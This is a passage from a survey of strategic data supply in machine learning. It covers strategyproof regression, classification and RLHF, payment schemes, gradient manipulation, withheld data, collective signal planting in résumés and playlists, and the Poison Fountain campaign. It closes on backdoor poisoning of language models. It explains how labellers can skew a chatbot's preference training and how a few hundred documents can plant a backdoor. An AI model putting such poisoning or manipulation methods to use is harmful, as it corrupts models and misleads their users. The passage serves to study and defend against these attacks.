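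Suppose a labeller on the left wants a higher value than the line gives. Only a false label below the line can change the result. The new line must still split the right group evenly, so it crosses the old line among the right-hand inputs and lies entirely above or below it on the left. Lowering a label cannot raise the middle of the left group, so the new line is lower there, which is worse for the labeller. With more variables, the methods rely on a version of the ham sandwich theorem, which says that one flat cut can halve several objects at once.

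Resistant lines can have a larger squared error than the ordinary least-squares fit. Suppose there are two inputs, each with 51 labels of 0 and 50 labels of 1. The resistant line is then y = 0, and its squared error is again almost twice the minimum.

### Labellers who supply categories

*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) studies yes-or-no labels. Each labeller reports labels for their own items and wants the classifier to match as many of their true labels as possible. Suppose the learner must approve everything or reject everything, and goes with the majority of reported labels. Labeller 1 would approve two items and reject one, and labeller 2 would reject two. If both report truthfully, the learner rejects everything, which is wrong for two of labeller 1's three items. If labeller 1 instead reports three approvals, the learner approves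 everything, which is wrong for only one of labeller 1's items.

The learner can prevent this by counting all of a labeller's labels towards whichever classifier that labeller prefers. This rule is group strategyproof, but it can be inaccurate. Suppose labeller 1 approves 51 items and rejects 50, while labeller 2 rejects 101. The rule counts 101 labels for approving everything and 101 for rejecting everything. If ties go to approval, the learner approves everything and makes 151 errors, whereas rejecting everything would have caused 51.

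No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a factor below three. To see why, compare three cases:

| Case | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Approves 101 | Approves 50, rejects 51 |
| II | Approves 101 | Rejects 101 |
| III | Approves 51, rejects 50 | Rejects 101 |

Cases I and II differ only in labeller 2's labels, and labeller 2 prefers rejection in both. If the rule approved in one case and rejected in the other, labeller 2 could turn the approval into a rejection by reporting the labels from the other case. A rule that labellers can't gain from misreporting to must therefore give the same result in both cases and, by the same argument for labeller 1, in cases II and III. Such a rule makes 151 errors instead of 51 in case III if it always approves, or in case I if it always rejects.

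Meir and colleagues showed that randomness reduces the loss. For n equally important labellers, the factors below compare the number of errors a rule makes, or the average number if the rule is random, with the minimum.

| Setting | Rule | Guaranteed factor | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | Count each labeller's labels for their favourite | 3 | 3 without randomness |
| Two classifiers | Choose at random, with odds given by the squares of those counts | 2 | 2 |
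| Many classifiers, same inputs for all | One fixed labeller decides | 2n − 1 | Grows in proportion to n without randomness |
| Many classifiers, same inputs for all | A labeller picked at random decides | 3 − 2/n | 3 − 2/n |

The random dictator does well for such a crude rule. Let dᵢ be the number of labels on which the best overall classifier disagrees with labeller i. Labeller i's favourite classifier disagrees with i at most dᵢ times, so it differs from the best classifier on at most 2dᵢ inputs and disagrees with any other labeller j at most 2dᵢ + dⱼ times. Averaging over all pairs would give three times the minimum number of errors, but the bound falls to 3 − 2/n times because each favourite disagrees with its own labeller at most dᵢ times, not 3dᵢ. If the five hospitals all labelled the same scans, this rule would make at most 2.6 times the minimum number of errors on average, though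 an unlucky draw could do worse.

The hospitals would all have to care about the same inputs. Otherwise, for some sets of classifiers, the factor for any deterministic strategyproof rule grows with the number of labels.

Sampling can give labellers another reason to lie. A labeller who would reject most items might receive a sample of only items they approve of. Honest labels would then produce the wrong classifier, so the labeller would do better to lie even if nobody else takes part. This makes exact strategyproofness practically impossible with sampled inputs. In one version, Meir's group assumed that labellers tell the truth unless lying gains them at least a small amount ε. Under that assumption, the random dictator's factor holds almost exactly with enough samples.

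### Labellers who compare answers

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied labellers who compare a chatbot's answers. Each of k labellers receives n fixed pairs. Every answer has d known features, φ₁ to φ_d, which might measure its length or formality. Labeller i's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of these features, with private weights θᵢ:

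rᵢ = θᵢ₁φ₁ + θᵢ₂φ₂ + … + θᵢ_dφ_d.

An honest labeller chooses between answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so they usually choose the better answer. A strategic labeller picks false weights and makes every choice as if those weights were real. The developer uses these choices to train a *policy*, which determines how the chatbot answers, and aims to maximise *welfare*, the average of the labellers' true rewards.

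The training algorithm is strategyproof if, for every labeller and whatever the others report,

expected reward with honest weights ≥ expected reward with any false weights.

A learning algorithm is ε-strategyproof if false weights can raise the labeller's expected reward by at most ε. The labeller must choose the weights before making any comparisons and may not flip individual choices afterwards. This restriction separates lying from correcting an unlucky sample, but the guarantees therefore do not cover labellers who alter selected comparisons.

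Standard preference training, which is implicitly a Borda count, gives labellers a reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two methods designed for labellers with different tastes also give them one. One of these methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates the weight each labeller puts on each feature of an answer, then maximises a cautious estimate of welfare. Suppose labeller 1 cares only about the first of two features and labeller 2 only about the second, each with weight 1. Answer a has features (0.5, 0.5) and answer b has (0.75, 0). With plenty of honest data, a wins because its total reward is 1 and b's is 0.75. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, with weights (1, −1), the apparent total for a falls to 0.5 and b wins. Labeller 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeller 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. The same lie can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF,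 which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

A lie about a feature nobody cares about can do much more damage. Suppose four labellers each give accuracy a weight of 0.25, and a fifth gives humour a weight of 1. Answer a scores almost 1 for accuracy. Answer b scores 0.01 for humour, and its length score is very slightly higher than a's accuracy score. If the fifth labeller claims to care only about length, with weight 1, b wins. The fifth labeller gains 0.01, and the other four together lose almost 1.

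Kleine Buening's group concludes from an example of this kind that one strategic labeller can make the policy "almost arbitrarily bad". This is right proportionally, since nearly all the welfare is lost, but the absolute loss is smaller than stated by a factor of k, the number of labellers, because the proof sums their rewards whereas the paper defines welfare as the average. If all weight vectors have length at most B and all feature vectors have length at most L, one report can change an answer's average reward by at most 2BL/k. A single liar can therefore do severe damage when the other labellers' preferences are weak or nearly balanced, but not when a large group strongly prefers one answer.

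### What exact strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that no strategyproof algorithm can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeller who gives a reward of 1 to their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 to their second choice and almost 0 to the rest. A strategyproof training algorithm would then be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, it either has a dictator, a labeller whose favourite always wins, or can only ever choose between two answers at most. An algorithm limited to two answers does badly when every labeller dislikes both. If there is a dictator, the result is bad when all the other labellers rank the dictator's favourite last and the dictator's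 second choice first. With five labellers, the dictator's favourite then has an average welfare of about 0.2, compared with almost 1 for the second choice.

Choosing the dictator at random does not help. If every labeller has a different favourite but they all share the same second choice, a random dictator never picks that second choice, so average welfare is again about 1/k. If no reward is negative, a random dictator always achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare, so it reaches the limit.

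In classification, the same rule stayed within a factor of three. Two classifiers that both agree with one labeller on most inputs must also agree with each other on most inputs, so the dictator's favourite cannot be far from a good compromise. This reasoning fails for chatbot answers, because a labeller can like two answers equally while everyone else loves one and hates the other.

### The pessimistic median

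To do better, Kleine Buening's group gives up exact strategyproofness and restricts the problem. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that the data make plausible.
3. Pick one plausible set of weights per labeller and take the median for each feature separately. Repeating this for every possible pick gives a set of plausible medians.
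4. Choose the policy whose worst expected reward over those plausible medians is highest.

The main assumption is that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently. If every feature can range from −1 to 1 and the weights are known exactly, the best policy sets a feature to 1 when its median weight is positive and to −1 when its median weight is negative. With an odd number of labellers, this is a majority vote on each feature. A labeller who wants more formality and loses the vote cannot change the outcome by exaggerating, so honesty is exactly optimal.

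With estimated weights, errors can change the sign of a median, and a lie can occasionally help. The possible gain for labeller i is, with high probability, at most of order

κᵢ√(d/n),

up to logarithmic factors. The number κᵢ is large if the labeller's comparisons say little about some features that a policy might use. It depends only on the pairs, so the labeller cannot affect it. For a fixed κᵢ, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

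If the labellers are honest, or follow any other strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, the policy falls short of the best welfare by at most of order

√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the features that the best policy uses. The first term is the cost of using medians instead of means, and the second is the cost of limited data. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second, unless each also makes many more comparisons. With 100 labellers, ten features and κ* = 1, the second term falls to 0.1 only when each labeller makes ten million comparisons. The bounds leave out constants, so this shows the scaling rather than a practical requirement, but it is not encouraging.

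The assumption that features are independent also limits the result. Features often conflict, since an answer can hardly be both very short and very thorough. The election example also violates this assumption, because making one answer more likely always makes another less likely.

The bound also requires the median weight to approach the mean as the number of labellers grows. This happens if the weights are distributed symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers give a feature weight 1 and 40 per cent give it weight −2. The mean is −0.2, so less of the feature would increase welfare. But the median is 1 however many labellers there are, so the algorithm chooses more. The method is therefore poorly suited to cases where a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority.

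### Charging labellers for their influence

Payments can avoid this loss of accuracy. The best-known scheme, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, chooses the result with the highest total reported reward and charges each participant the amount by which their report lowers the others' reward. In the example with answers a and b, labeller 1 gained 0.25 by lying and lowered labeller 2's reward by 0.5. Under VCG, labeller 1 would pay that 0.5, so lying would not be worthwhile. More generally, a participant's reward minus the charge equals everyone's total reward minus an amount the participant cannot affect. Each participant therefore does best when the total is as high as possible, and reporting honestly lets the learner achieve that. Dekel's group notes that this works for regression with any loss function.

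Sun and co-authors (2024) apply this kind of charge when a language model is trained on several parties' reward models. A party whose reward model changes the result pays for the effect of that change on the other parties.

Payments are often impractical. Meir's group mentions legal and ethical objections, as well as banking and security problems on the internet. Chatbot users are unlikely to agree to pay for clicking a thumbs-down button. The scheme also requires everyone to value the result in money, so participants who can afford to pay more have more influence.

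Collusion is a more basic weakness of VCG. Suppose three labellers each value answer a at 1 and two others each value b at 1. Honest reports favour a by 3 to 2. If the two supporters of b both claim to value it at 10, b wins by 20 to 3. Neither pays anything, because b would still have won by 10 to 3 without either one's report. The median resists joint lies like this, but not bribes. In the earlier example, five hospitals wanted alarm thresholds of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The last two could pay hospital 3 to report 60 instead of 50. They would each gain 10 points and hospital 3 would lose 10, so they could make up its loss and still be better off.

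### Paying labellers for agreement

*Peer prediction*, which is useful when nobody can check the right answer, pays labellers according to how their reports relate to other people's reports on the same items. The simplest version pays for agreement, but labellers could then earn the maximum by all choosing the first answer every time. A better version subtracts the rate at which two labellers' answers match when they are labelling *different* items, which measures agreement by chance.

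Suppose two labellers each identify the better answer 80 per cent of the time, independently, and the better answer comes first half the time. If they are honest, their choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on the same item and 0.5 on different items, so the average payment, which is the difference between the two, is 0.18. If both always choose the first answer, their choices always match, whether the items are the same or different, so they earn nothing.

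Labellers can still collude by agreeing to answer a different question from the one asked. Suppose two labellers always choose the longer answer, and the longer answer comes first half the time. Their labels match on every item they share, but only half the time when each labels a different item. They earn the difference, 0.5, which is almost three times what honest work earns. More sophisticated payment schemes use a proper scoring rule to reward reports that help predict other labellers' reports, but colluders who share a signal can exploit those too.

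Peer prediction also assumes that labellers care mainly about the payment. A labeller who wants to influence the chatbot will still lie if the influence is worth more to them than the lost pay. When people sincerely disagree, a labeller with unusual tastes may earn more by imitating the majority than by answering honestly. Such imitation hides disagreement that the developer may want to learn about.

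### Paying for misreported gradients

Participants in joint training can also misreport *gradients*, which indicate how the model should change to reduce the loss on their data. In *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, Chen and Wang (2026) studied participants who exchange model parameters with their neighbours rather than with a central server. A participant can scale up its gradients to pull the model towards its own data, or add noise to them to make competitors' models worse.

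If N participants estimate the mean of their values and participant i multiplies its gradients by a factor a, the estimate converges to

(a yᵢ + sum of the other values) / (a + N − 1).

If three participants have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the third can move the result from 0.53 to 0.68 by tripling its gradients. Claiming three times as much data would have the same effect.

In Chen and Wang's payment scheme, each pair of neighbours calculates, for both of them,

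‖θₜ₊₁ − 2θₜ + θₜ₋₁‖²,

where θₜ is a participant's parameters at step t. This measures how much the latest change in the parameters differs from the one before it, which tends to be large when a participant amplifies its gradients or adds noise. The neighbour with the larger value pays the other an amount proportional to the difference. Both neighbours already have the numbers, so they can check the bill, and the payments always balance.

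For convex losses, the total gain from manipulation stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts, and the model still converges to the true optimum. A stricter limit requires larger payments. The guarantee is weaker than those of VCG and the median because it holds only if everyone else is honest. Chen and Wang also tested five participants arranged in a circle, who learned to recognise handwriting or predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Two of them manipulated their gradients. Without payments, these two gained more as they amplified their gradients or added noise, but large enough payments made honesty their best choice.

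The scheme does not cover malicious participants, who could even collect money by consistently using very small gradients. Chen and Wang do not analyse collusion, but participants pay only their neighbours, and neighbours who collude can return the money. In the circle of five, three adjacent colluders would be enough for the middle one to manipulate its gradients without paying an outsider.

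## Data withheld or coordinated by the people who supply it

Medians and payments protect a learner against false reports, but a supplier can also mislead it by choosing which true ones to submit. In the first section, hospital 5 could reverse the choice between two models by withholding 21 scans, and every scan it handed over would be genuine. A learner can allow for this selection if it knows how much data each supplier holds, but it often doesn't. Groups of suppliers can do more by agreeing on what each member will hand over or change.

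### Choosing which samples to show

*When Samples Are Strategically Selected* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) describes a professor who wants the head of department to interview a job candidate. The head has time to read only a few of the candidate's papers, and the professor, who knows them all, chooses which ones. The professor cannot forge or alter a paper.

Suppose a candidate has written 50 papers. The head reads one and offers an interview if it is good. The table shows the chance of an interview for a strong candidate and for a weak one.

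| Share of good papers (strong / weak candidate) | Head reads a random paper | Professor picks the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 0.5% | 5% / 0.5% | 92% / 22% |
| 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% | almost 100% / 92% |

The professor's choice helps the head when good papers are rare, because a strong candidate probably has at least one and a weak candidate probably has none. If good papers are common, almost every candidate has one to show, so the head learns very little from seeing one.

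The head can fix this by adding an irrelevant requirement, such as that the 42nd letter of the paper must be a vowel, which leaves the professor fewer papers to choose from. If one paper in 20 meets the requirement, a strong candidate has a good paper that meets it about 91 per cent of the time, and a weak candidate about 12 per cent. The head should choose the requirement only shortly before the decision, or candidates could write their papers to fit.

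Zhang and colleagues proved a general rule for a single sample. Let g(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that a good and a bad source produce sample x. The best policies accept x when the ratio g(x)/b(x) is above some threshold. To see why, let g(S) be the chance that one sample from a good source falls in the accepted set S. With n samples to choose from, the supplier of a good source succeeds with probability

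1 − (1 − g(S))ⁿ,

and the same formula with b(S) applies to a bad source. If S contained samples with a lower ratio than some samples outside it, the learner could swap the two while keeping g(S) the same. That would lower b(S), so bad sources would succeed less often and good ones just as often.

Selection still has a cost. As n grows, the best achievable acceptance rates p_g and p_b for good and bad sources satisfy

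1 − p_g = (1 − p_b)ʳ,

where r is the largest value of the ratio. In the second row of the table r is 19, so the head can reduce both kinds of error to about 11 per cent. One paper picked at random would give 5 per cent.

Asking for more samples helps. With very many papers to choose from and r = 19, Zhang and colleagues' bound on the error falls to about 5 per cent when the head reads ten. But the best policy is no longer always to ask for the highest-scoring samples. Suppose a good source produces two kinds of sample equally often, while two bad sources each produce a different one of those kinds 99 per cent of the time. A learner that asks for one sample of each kind, chosen from ten, accepts the good source 99.8 per cent of the time and either bad one less than 10 per cent of the time.

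These results are theoretical, and the vowel requirement works only if the head knows roughly how many papers there are. If the weak candidate in the second row secretly had 500 papers instead of 50, that candidate would pass 71 per cent of the time. A head of department can look up a candidate's publications, but a firm that buys data usually can't see what the vendor left out.

### Withholding facts about oneself

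People can also withhold single facts from a model used to evaluate them. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of American college admissions. Applicants may submit scores from either the SAT or the ACT, and some take both tests and report only the better score. The college cannot tell these applicants apart from those who took only one test.

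Suppose a college wants to accept applicants who report only a high ACT score, but reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. It can't do both, because anyone in the second group can join the first by hiding the SAT score. In Krishnaswamy and colleagues' example, the college makes the fewest errors by rejecting everyone who reports only an ACT score, including honest applicants who took only that test.

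A classifier is *truthful* in this setting if leaving out a fact never improves anyone's result. Krishnaswamy's group designed three methods that guarantee this:

- **Minimum cut** lists every possible application and counts the errors from accepting or rejecting it. It then finds the decisions with the fewest errors, subject to never rejecting a full application while accepting a shortened version of it. This is optimal if the college knows exactly how common each application is, but it overfits when there are many facts and little data.
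- **Hill-climbing** trains several classifiers, each of which requires certain facts and rejects anyone who doesn't report them. An applicant succeeds if any of the classifiers accepts, so hiding a fact can only remove chances. Training improves one classifier at a time, using the applicants whom all the others reject, and always converges. With n classifiers of complexity d and m training examples, the error on new applicants exceeds the training error by at most of order √(dn/m), up to logarithmic factors.
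- **Incentive-compatible logistic regression** adds up points for each reported fact and never gives a negative number of points, so a blank can't beat an answer.

The group tested these methods on credit data from four countries, with equal numbers of good and bad borrowers. They first deleted a fifth of all values at random to imitate data missing for innocent reasons. A standard method fills each gap with the average or most common value, so borrowers gain by hiding anything worse than that. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the methods when they used all the available facts, sorted into categories.

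| Country | Standard regression, honest borrowers | Standard regression, strategic borrowers | Incentive-compatible regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9 | 72.3 | 80.5 |
| Germany | 65.9 | 55.4 | 65.3 |
| Poland | 78.3 | 50.3 | 77.3 |
| Taiwan | 69.7 | 50.1 | 66.7 |

Strategic withholding made the standard method no better than a coin toss in two countries, while the truthful method lowered accuracy by at most three points. The simulated borrowers knew the classifier and always found their best response, so real borrowers would probably do less damage. The training data was also honest, and these guarantees would not apply if a lender trained on applications from people who had already learned to withhold information. Zhang and Conitzer show in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* that ordinary empirical risk minimisation has no useful guarantee when people manipulate their own features,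 but a version that takes their incentives into account does.

### When silence reveals the worst

A learner might try to avoid these problems by treating a supplier's silence as a sign of poor data. Suppose three suppliers have data of quality 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Each can prove its quality at no cost or say nothing, and each wants the learner to think its data is as good as possible.

If the learner assigns a silent supplier the average quality, 0.8, the supplier with 0.9 does better by disclosing. A silent supplier must then have either 0.8 or 0.7, so the average falls to 0.75, and the supplier with 0.8 discloses too. Only the supplier with 0.7 stays silent, which reveals its quality as clearly as disclosure would. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it always happened, learners would not need to worry about withheld data.

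It fails when some suppliers have nothing to disclose. Suppose there are many suppliers, with the three qualities equally common, and half of the suppliers at each level have never measured their data. If everyone with a measurement of 0.9 or 0.8 discloses it, the silent suppliers are the half without measurements, whose average quality is 0.8, and the sixth who measured 0.7. Silence is then worth

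(1/2 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.7) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 0.775.

Suppliers that measured 0.8 still disclose, but those that measured 0.7 do better by staying silent, so the process stops there. They gain 0.075 at the expense of the suppliers that really had no measurement. Even if only a tenth of suppliers had no measurement, silence would be worth 0.725, so those that measured 0.7 would still stay silent.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues note the same limit. If every applicant has every fact, a college can reject anyone who leaves one out, so all of them will report everything. This is harder when some applicants leave out a fact because they don't have it. Learners can sometimes stop suppliers from falsely claiming to have no result by requiring them to register each test before they know its result. The Arena auditors' proposal to publish every variant's score would have had a similar effect.

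Unravelling also requires proof. Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, study users who report a whole data set that the learner can't verify. In the simplest case, the true data implies that the best setting for a model is some number w between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, but the user wants w + b. A user whom the learner took at their word would exaggerate, so the learner can rely only on vague reports. Suppose these are just "low", for w below a cut-off t, and "high". The learner responds with the middle of the reported range, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. A user exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two, which requires

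t + b = ½(t/2 + (1 + t)/2), or t = ½ − 2b.

A cut-off above zero exists only if the conflict, b, is less than 1/4. Otherwise, every user would rather report "high", and the learner does best to ignore the reports.

### Groups that coordinate their data

One person's data rarely affects a model trained on millions of records, but a coordinated group can have much more influence. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a fraction α of a platform's users who agree on how to change their own data.

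The group can *plant a signal*. For instance, freelancers might put the same rare formatting mark in their résumés so that the platform's model learns to associate the mark with a sought-after skill. In the strongest version, each member adds the signal and also changes their own label to the target skill. The success rate S(α) is the probability that the model assigns the target label to a person who uses the signal. If the platform's classifier is optimal for the data it receives,

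S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) ξΔ,

where ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. The number Δ is the largest lead that any other label has over the target in such data.

The proof compares the two sources of data at each input x that contains the signal. The group supplies αP*(x), all with the target label, where P* is the distribution of its altered data. Everyone else supplies (1 − α)P₀(x), in which another label leads the target by at most Δ. The target can therefore lose only where P*(x) ≤ ((1 − α)/α)P₀(x)Δ. Summing this bound over all inputs that contain the signal gives a failure rate of at most ((1 − α)/α)ξΔ.

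The group's success depends most on how rare the signal is. If one ordinary record in a thousand contains the signal and Δ is 1, a group with 1 per cent of the data succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, but the formula guarantees almost no success for a group with 0.1 per cent. If nobody else uses the signal, a group of any size succeeds in theory. Real classifiers are not optimal, which weakens the guarantee, and Hardt and colleagues corrected their treatment of that effect in a 2024 revision.

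Changing a label may be impossible or dishonest. In a weaker version, only members who already have the target label add the signal. If every kind of person has the target label with probability at least p, the bound for an optimal classifier becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) ξ.

With α = 0.01 and p = 0.1, the formula multiplies ξ by 900 instead of 99, so the signal has to be about nine times rarer. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* improves on this strategy by having the other members avoid anything that resembles the signal. It also shows how a group can estimate its chances of success from its members' pooled data before anyone takes a risk. Those estimates become more accurate as the number of members grows, so a group with a given share of users can make better estimates on a larger platform.

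A group can also *erase a signal*, so that the model ignores some piece of information. Video makers might want a platform to ignore the length of their videos. Members leave their features unchanged but give each item the label that would be most likely if nobody knew the length. Let τ measure how much the length changes the label probabilities on average. For an optimal classifier,

S(α) ≥ 1 − 2((1 − α)/α) τ.

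This usually takes a much larger group than planting a signal, where there is little or no existing pattern to overcome, because the group has to outweigh a real pattern in everyone else's data. With τ = 0.05, the bound guarantees 90 per cent success only if half of all users join.

### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested signal planting on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times, using 25,000 of the résumés, to predict which of ten computing skills each person had.

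When members changed both text and labels, they consistently controlled the prediction with less than 0.5 per cent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they changed only the text, they needed about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the target skill, which was between 1 and 5 per cent of the whole data set, depending on how common the skill was. The model then included the skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first.

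Longer training made the group more successful, as the theory predicts for a classifier closer to the optimum, so training a model well doesn't by itself make a platform safer. However, the experiment didn't include a platform that was looking for the group's signal, which is easy to delete once someone notices it because almost nobody else uses it.

Groups also have to recruit. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs c, that members receive the full benefit S(α) and that outsiders receive a share γ of it. Joining is worthwhile only if

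S(α) > c/(1 − γ).

If the cost of joining is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, nobody has a selfish reason to join until the success rate passes 40 per cent. If outsiders get 90 per cent of the benefit, joining is never in anyone's own interest. In the résumé case, any freelancer who learns about the mark can use it without having helped to train the model.

### Mistakes, rival groups and privacy

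Members also make mistakes. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, extended the résumé experiment by having some members use the wrong mark or put it in the wrong place, which in some cases cut the success rate from nearly 100 per cent to under 60. A group with 0.25 per cent of the data, in which 10 per cent of members made mistakes, did better than a group with 0.5 per cent, in which 40 per cent did. The larger group still had more members who followed the instructions correctly (about 0.30 per cent of the data against 0.23), so the mistakes seem to have reduced the group's success rather than just failing to add to it.

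Other groups can interfere too. In tests on text classification and recommendations, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a second group could reduce the first group's success from nearly complete to almost 25 per cent. Groups could also help each other unintentionally. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies.

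In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated fans who add an artist's song at carefully chosen places in their own playlists. They used a recommender model released publicly by a major streaming platform. A group of 0.025 per cent multiplied the song's recommendations by up to 25. If streams rose in proportion, a song that earned $40 from 10,000 streams would earn $1,000, though listeners may not play everything a platform recommends.

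Platforms can weaken such groups, sometimes without meaning to. *Differential privacy* limits how much one person's data can affect a trained model. A common training method does this by capping each record's influence on every update and adding random noise. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, found that this method also made collective action less effective, in theory and in tests on several data sets.

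Differential privacy limits a group's influence less as the group grows. If one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, then k people together can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε), ignoring a small correction. With ε = 0.1, one person can raise a probability by at most about 11 per cent, but 50 people can raise it by a factor of up to 148. Strong privacy therefore means that a group needs more people to succeed, but it does not rule out success. It also reduces users' influence over the platform, which regulators who require it may not intend.

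### Data strikes

Users can also put pressure on a company by withdrawing data. Vincent and co-authors examined such *data strikes* in a 2019 study, and later used the term *data leverage* for the ways people can reduce, stop, redirect or manipulate what they contribute. Some social media users already do this on a small scale by sharing screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the platform's algorithm does not promote the originals.

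A strike by a random selection of users has little effect. The error of a simple average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of records n grows, so losing 10 per cent of the records increases the error by only about 5 per cent. To double the error, three quarters of all users would have to strike. By comparison, the freelancers who planted a signal needed less than 0.5 per cent of the data.

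Data strikes are more effective when the strikers have data that nobody else can supply. If everyone in a small town stopped sharing their location with a navigation app, the app would have no live traffic data there, even though it had lost only a tiny fraction of its records. But a strike affects only new data unless the company also has to delete what it already holds. Users who strike by leaving a service also lose the use of it.

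### Campaigns to corrupt scraped data

In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed corrupted material to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Red Hot Cyber reports that the organisers see sabotage as the only way left to stop AI. They have no faith in regulation, because the technology is already too widespread and the largest companies lobby against government interference.

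A Reddit community founded the same month spreads invented stories, hoping that AI systems will repeat them. It had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

The clearest sign of an effect so far came in June 2026, when AI answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely reported that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes this partly to the Reddit group, which had been spreading a story about Vance and rabies, and partly to the software's errors in combining sources. The system was summarising search results, so the episode doesn't show that anyone had corrupted a model's training.

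It is unknown whether Poison Fountain has damaged any model. Landymore questions how many website owners will take part and notes that AI companies may be able to filter out the material. The next section covers how many documents are needed to plant a backdoor, but those results concern rare triggers and don't show that making a model worse in general would be equally easy.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". The most obvious victims are people who trust a model's false answer, and most of them have no say in how AI companies behave. False pages also mislead human readers. If filtering is expensive, the damage could fall mainly on universities and small developers, which are less able to afford it than the largest companies.

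### Bargaining or sabotage

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". In their view, users and platforms want different things, and users may legitimately pursue their own interests through the data they share. This reasonably describes the music fans, who can put any song they like in their own playlists. Baumann (2025) adds in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same.

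The freelancers are a harder case. A member who has the skill and adds a mark to their résumé isn't lying, but one who falsely claims the skill is, and the lie harms employers and other freelancers as well as the platform. The mathematics is nearly the same in both cases, so a platform can't tell from the statistics alone whether it faces a labour dispute or a fraud.

A data strike is the clearest example of bargaining. The strikers withhold their own data, say what they want in return, and can resume supplying it if they get it. Poison Fountain does none of this. It offers AI companies no terms they could accept, and nobody can recall corrupted text once other people have copied it. Its organisers describe it as an attempt to cause damage, so "sabotage" is a fair description.

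If machine intelligence really threatened humanity and no government would act, sabotage might still be justified despite some damage to AI systems and their users. That argument depends on the size of the threat and on whether poisoning would reduce it, and a campaign that only makes chatbots less reliable might not. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, discusses the suggestion that poisoning is a new form of civil disobedience. He accepts that people can often manipulate these systems, but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content. Protesters who practise civil disobedience also traditionally act in the open and accept the consequences, whereas poisoned data works best when nobody can identify it or trace who supplied it.

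## Poisoned documents in the training data of language models

A poisoner rarely controls more than a tiny share of a language model's training text. A classic theorem shows that the unavoidable damage to the model's average performance is then tiny too. But a backdoor causes damage on inputs that rarely occur in ordinary use, and experiments published since 2025 show that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant one.

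### A limit on learning from malicious examples

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner who receives each example from an honest source with probability 1 − b and from an adversary with probability b. The adversary knows the true rule, the algorithm and everything the algorithm has done so far. For any class of rules that meets a very weak condition, no algorithm can guarantee an error below

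b/(1 − b).

If 10 per cent of the examples are malicious, for instance, this limit is about 11 per cent.

A simplified version of the proof uses two diagnostic rules that disagree only about one rare kind of growth, which the first rule classifies as malignant and the second as benign. The learner has 10,000 scans, of which 9,900 are honest and 100 are malicious, and one honest scan in 99 shows the rare growth. If the first rule is true, the honest scans include 100 rare growths labelled malignant, and the adversary adds 100 labelled benign. If the second rule is true, both sets of labels are reversed. In both cases the data contain 100 of each, so the learner can only guess. A wrong guess produces an error of 1/99, which is b/(1 − b) for b = 0.01. Ten times as much data would not help, because it would contain 1,000 of each.

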